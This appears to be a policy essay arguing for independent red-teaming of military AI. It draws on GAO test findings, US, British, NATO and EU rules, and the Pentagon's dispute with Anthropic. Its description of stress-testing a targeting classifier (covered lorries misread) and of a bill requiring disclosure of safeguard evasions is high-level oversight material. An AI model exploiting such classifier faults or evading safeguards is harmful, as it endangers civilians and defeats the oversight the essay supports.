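Test officials told GAO that programme offices tried to avoid security tests until about 2014, arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements and so there was nothing to evaluate. GAO thinks the Pentagon probably designed a whole generation of weapons this way. Testers found weaknesses that could make a mission fail in nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017.

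Repairs are harder once a weapon is in use. Officials on one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons have to return to particular places to be updated.

The same would be true of the drone. If a red team finds the tarpaulin fault in a prototype, engineers can photograph some covered lorries and retrain the classifier. If it finds the fault after 1,000 drones have reached the front, the army has to choose between grounding them in the middle of a battle and flying them with a known defect.

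American law already bars large weapons programmes from entering full production before they finish operational testing. This rule is hard to apply to rented software, because a language model on a vendor's server has no production stage to delay. An equivalent rule for Maven would withhold live targeting data from a new model until a red team has reported and an official has replied.

### A named official who must answer

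According to one test report that GAO reviewed, a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 faults found in an earlier assessment. The testers used the old faults to take control of the system again. Programme officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error. GAO gives no average repair rate, so this one programme may be far from typical.

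Other officials questioned the results because the testers had more information about the weapon than an enemy would, which they thought made the tests unrealistic. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra information makes up for limits on time and money that testers face and real attackers don't. The testers had the better argument, but nobody in GAO's account was responsible for settling the dispute.

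The report also has to reach the right person intact. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published a doctrine note on red teams that challenge a commander's plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the note recommends keeping the red team separate from the intelligence staff, even when both study the same problem, and sending their reports through different approval chains. The note is not binding and deals with plans rather than machines, but the same reasoning applies to both. If the drone's programme office approved the red team's report, it could move the tarpaulin fault to a footnote.

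A senior officer outside the programme office, with the power to ground the drone, should sign a reply to each serious finding within, say, 30 days. The officer would choose whether to repair the fault, restrict the drone, withdraw it or accept the risk. Accepting a risk can be right in a war, but the officer should have to write down why. Congress already uses a milder version of this rule. When GAO makes a recommendation, the head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done in response.

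### Retesting after repair

The 19 uncorrected faults came to light only because a second team tried them again. GAO describes another test in which the team exploited 10 weaknesses that earlier assessments had found. The hackers who attacked the F-15's data station in 2019 also found faults that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix.

The red team should recheck every repair of a fault that could kill someone. Checking only a sample costs less, but it can miss repairs that don't work. If engineers report 15 repairs and 3 don't work, a team that rechecks 5 at random has about a one-in-four chance of missing all 3.

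Repairs to AI also need a wider retest than most software patches. After retraining on pictures of covered farm lorries, the classifier might recognise those lorries but fail when the tarpaulin is another colour. It might also classify every covered lorry as civilian, including the enemy's. The red team should therefore repeat the original attack, try variations the engineers haven't seen, and rerun the tests the classifier passed before.

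The original team can usually retest a fix most quickly because it knows how the attack worked. Adding one or two new members would help, since people who have spent a month testing one kind of cover, such as tarpaulins, may not think to test another, such as snow.

### A route to legislators

In the early 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, wanted the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at its new troop carrier, the Bradley, with fuel and ammunition on board. The Army preferred more limited tests. After members of Congress took up the argument, the Army tested loaded vehicles and changed the Bradley to make it safer for the soldiers inside. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring realistic live-fire tests of such weapons. The Pentagon can waive a full test only if it certifies to Congress that the test would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

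Legislators can hold hearings, withhold money and change the law, and they can read secret reports in closed session. But a member whose district builds a drone under review may not welcome findings about its faults, and few members have time to read a long technical report.

The defence committees could automatically receive a short summary whenever an official accepts a serious fault or misses the deadline for a reply. This reporting should not depend on a tester deciding to approach a sympathetic politician. The Pentagon's test office already reports to Congress, although the 2025 cuts left it with fewer staff.

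### Protection from reprisal

By Burton's account, his superiors tried to move him to Alaska during the dispute and dropped the idea when members of Congress asked about it. They later offered him a choice between another transfer and retirement, and he retired. Nira Schwartz, the engineer who criticised TRW's missile-defence software, lost her job and spent years in court.

American law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial danger to public safety. This would help an engineer fired by a testing firm for writing an honest report. But a client is more likely to punish an outside red team by never hiring it again, and it would be hard to prove that this was a reprisal.

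A contract could reduce that pressure by covering several systems over several years and having someone outside the programme office decide whether to renew it. This protection should cover careful testers whose findings turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they would report only the faults that nobody could dispute. It should not cover testers who leak secrets or invent results.

### What American policy requires now

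On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of their public release. A vendor's ability to meet this deadline will be a "primary procurement criterion", so one that needs longer could lose business.

The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board can't waive the laws on operational and live-fire testing, but on a plain reading it could waive most of the testing rules that exist only in Pentagon policy, which are the ones most likely to apply to a language model.

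The strategy also changes what officials get credit for. The AI office will rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. None of these measures includes faults found or repaired. A project leader who pauses for a month to fix a serious problem would look worse on speed and usage, and might see no benefit until much later. Adding the number of serious faults still open after 30 days to the monthly reports would take very little effort.

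Parts of the strategy could help a red team. The 30 days start at public release, so a vendor could double the testers' time by giving them the model a month earlier. The strategy also tells programme managers to enforce documented interfaces, which testers could use too.

In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy. Kane and Chaudhry criticise it for ordering the deployment of new models within a month and for naming no office responsible for assurance. The first criticism is mistaken. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum refers only to making models available "without delay". The second is partly right. The memorandum gives the director of national intelligence and the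 Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but it doesn't say who is accountable when a system fails those tests, and it provides no money for the work.

The testing methods were due on 3 October, but the government has to publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for joint red-team exercises with willing companies, mainly to protect the companies' own technology, and for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. These experts could serve on an outside red team, although the memorandum doesn't mention this.

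One clause could help with retesting. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, someone will have to approve each significant update and could require a new test first.

### The people who do the work

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon can carry out its policy on "Responsible AI", its term for making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. By February, the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and in April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). One of the ten posts is for an AI ethicist, but officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies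 during a reorganisation (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

The council that is supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In its 2022 plan, the Department of Defense had told the council to adopt a charter. More than four years later, the council still had none, and GAO warned that it might stop meeting again. GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both.

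GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These answers can't represent the Pentagon's 378 or more AI projects, and they date from summer 2025, before the new strategy. But if an office has no plan for monitoring, a red team that discovers a fault might have trouble finding anyone there to report it to.

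The reorganisation matters as much as the vacancies. Until August 2025 the head of the AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The office now comes under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also set up the Barrier Removal Board and so oversees both the Responsible AI staff and the board that can waive testing rules. A dispute between the staff and the board would no longer automatically reach anyone more senior, though one person could in principle balance the two jobs well.

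Since October the Pentagon has mostly continued to speed up. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and two months later the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The new command could be a good place for a team of experienced operators who test autonomous weapons. But the command will also want those weapons, so a team that answered to its commander would not be an outside team.

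### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require AI companies to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, and to disclose past evasions of safeguards and any worrying behaviour by the models. At least once every 90 days, companies would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. Vincent reported in October that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, and that the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

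Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour, starting from the day they discover that the problem is material. A company could therefore take three months to decide that a fault in a planning tool was material, report it a week later and still meet the deadline.

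The reports would go to the Pentagon. The bill gives outsiders no right to test anything, and Vincent describes deadlines for reporting faults but none for repairing them. The bill would still help a red team indirectly, because the Pentagon could pass on relevant reports and the testers could start with weaknesses the company already knew about. The $100 million threshold would probably exclude most small drone makers.

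### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. It requires each main defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, to whom a red team could address its report. Teams must also assess ethical risks and refer the most serious to senior committees or ministers. The Pentagon's rough equivalents to these officers are the Responsible AI leads whom its services and agencies appointed to carry out the 2022 plan. JSP 936 is an internal policy that the ministry can change, and it gives outsiders no right to test a system. The ministry also set up an ethics advisory panel that included outside experts, but gave it no formal power over decisions.

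NATO created its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help members apply the alliance's principles for responsible AI. The board's first major task was to develop a certification standard. A common standard could spare small countries from designing their own tests, and allies that share data have a reason to care about faults in each other's systems. But each ally buys most of its own weapons, and the board can't stop one from fielding a system that falls short of the standard.

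The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that international law suits military AI better and that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a company also sells a military model to civilians, the Act still covers the civilian use. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and report serious incidents. A European army that bought such a model would gain a little from those tests, but they would not cover the version connected to its maps and guns.

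| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Place for outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laws on operational and live-fire tests | The Pentagon, for large weapons programmes | Finish the tests before full production | None required |
| January 2026 AI strategy | The Pentagon's AI office, with vendors | Make new models deployable within 30 days of release | None |
| NSPM-11 | Heads of defence and intelligence agencies | Submit standard test methods and approve significant changes to AI systems | Possibly the reserve of outside experts |
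| Banks–Gillibrand bill (not yet law) | Companies with large Pentagon AI deals | Report incidents in 72 hours and material faults in seven days | None |
| JSP 936 | Senior responsible officers in British defence | Assess ethical risks and refer the worst upwards | Advice only |
| NATO review board | Representatives of the allies | Develop shared standards | Up to each ally |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, for purely military AI | Nothing | None |

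None of these rules requires an armed force to let an outside red team test an AI system or to fix the problems the team finds.

### The argument that delay costs lives

The Pentagon's strategy describes military AI as a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth has called slow testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force also argued for speed against a "fast-moving threat" (quoted in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

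Soldiers can die while they wait for a weapon that works. An enemy may be more willing to attack if it believes American forces are falling behind, although nobody can measure how much a month's delay weakens deterrence. Delaying an update is also risky because the older model stays in use with its known faults.

Suppose enemy drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and an AI-guided gun would halve that. Delaying the gun for a six-week red-team test would then lead to 1.5 more deaths on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the gun has a fault that would kill 20 people, and the test would catch that fault half the time, the test would prevent an average of one death, so the army should field the gun without waiting. If the chance of such a fault is 20 per cent, the test would prevent an average of two deaths, and the army should wait.

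The army won't know which of these percentages is right until somebody tests the gun. But it could deploy the gun at once in an area without civilian aircraft, with a soldier approving each shot, while the red team tests another copy. For an urgent weapon, this seems better than either a six-week wait or no test at all, provided that the restrictions stay in place until the official has answered the findings.

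Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but object to deploying AI faster without more capacity to evaluate it. They argue that soldiers won't trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and will work around it, so a rushed deployment may not be fast in practice. They also point out that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The missed deadline suggests that removing rules was not enough, though it doesn't prove that too little testing caused the delay.

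Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. This is true of many faults. For example, a drone that mistakes hay for shells kills farmers and wastes ammunition. It is less true when caution protects civilians but makes the mission somewhat harder, a conflict that a commander in a hurry will notice.

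The 30-day target is also the same for every system, although the argument for speed is much stronger for some than for others. A gun that protects a base under attack is needed urgently, while a new version of a planning tool that already works can usually wait another two weeks.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to control how a military uses its system. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

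The Pentagon holds that the government, not a company, should decide which lawful operations its forces carry out. It also has reason to worry that a supplier could restrict or alter a model during a war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company on 25 September. The two-to-one majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

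The outcome so far suggests that a supplier's conditions last only as long as the buyer can't easily go elsewhere. By May, eight other companies had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Pentagon would have found the limits harder to refuse if several leading suppliers had insisted on them, but that would also have strengthened the objection that companies were making decisions for an elected government.

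Limits on use also don't replace testing, because a company can prohibit autonomous weapons without knowing how often its model misreads a map. A company that permits every lawful use can still allow red-teaming. Part of the dispute was about reliability, and an outside team acceptable to both sides could have measured and reported how often Claude made dangerous errors in specific military tasks. The results would not have settled who should decide how to use Claude. Any testing rights that depended on Anthropic's terms would have ended when the Pentagon replaced Claude, so a red team's rights are more secure if they come from a statute or from the military's standard contract with every vendor.
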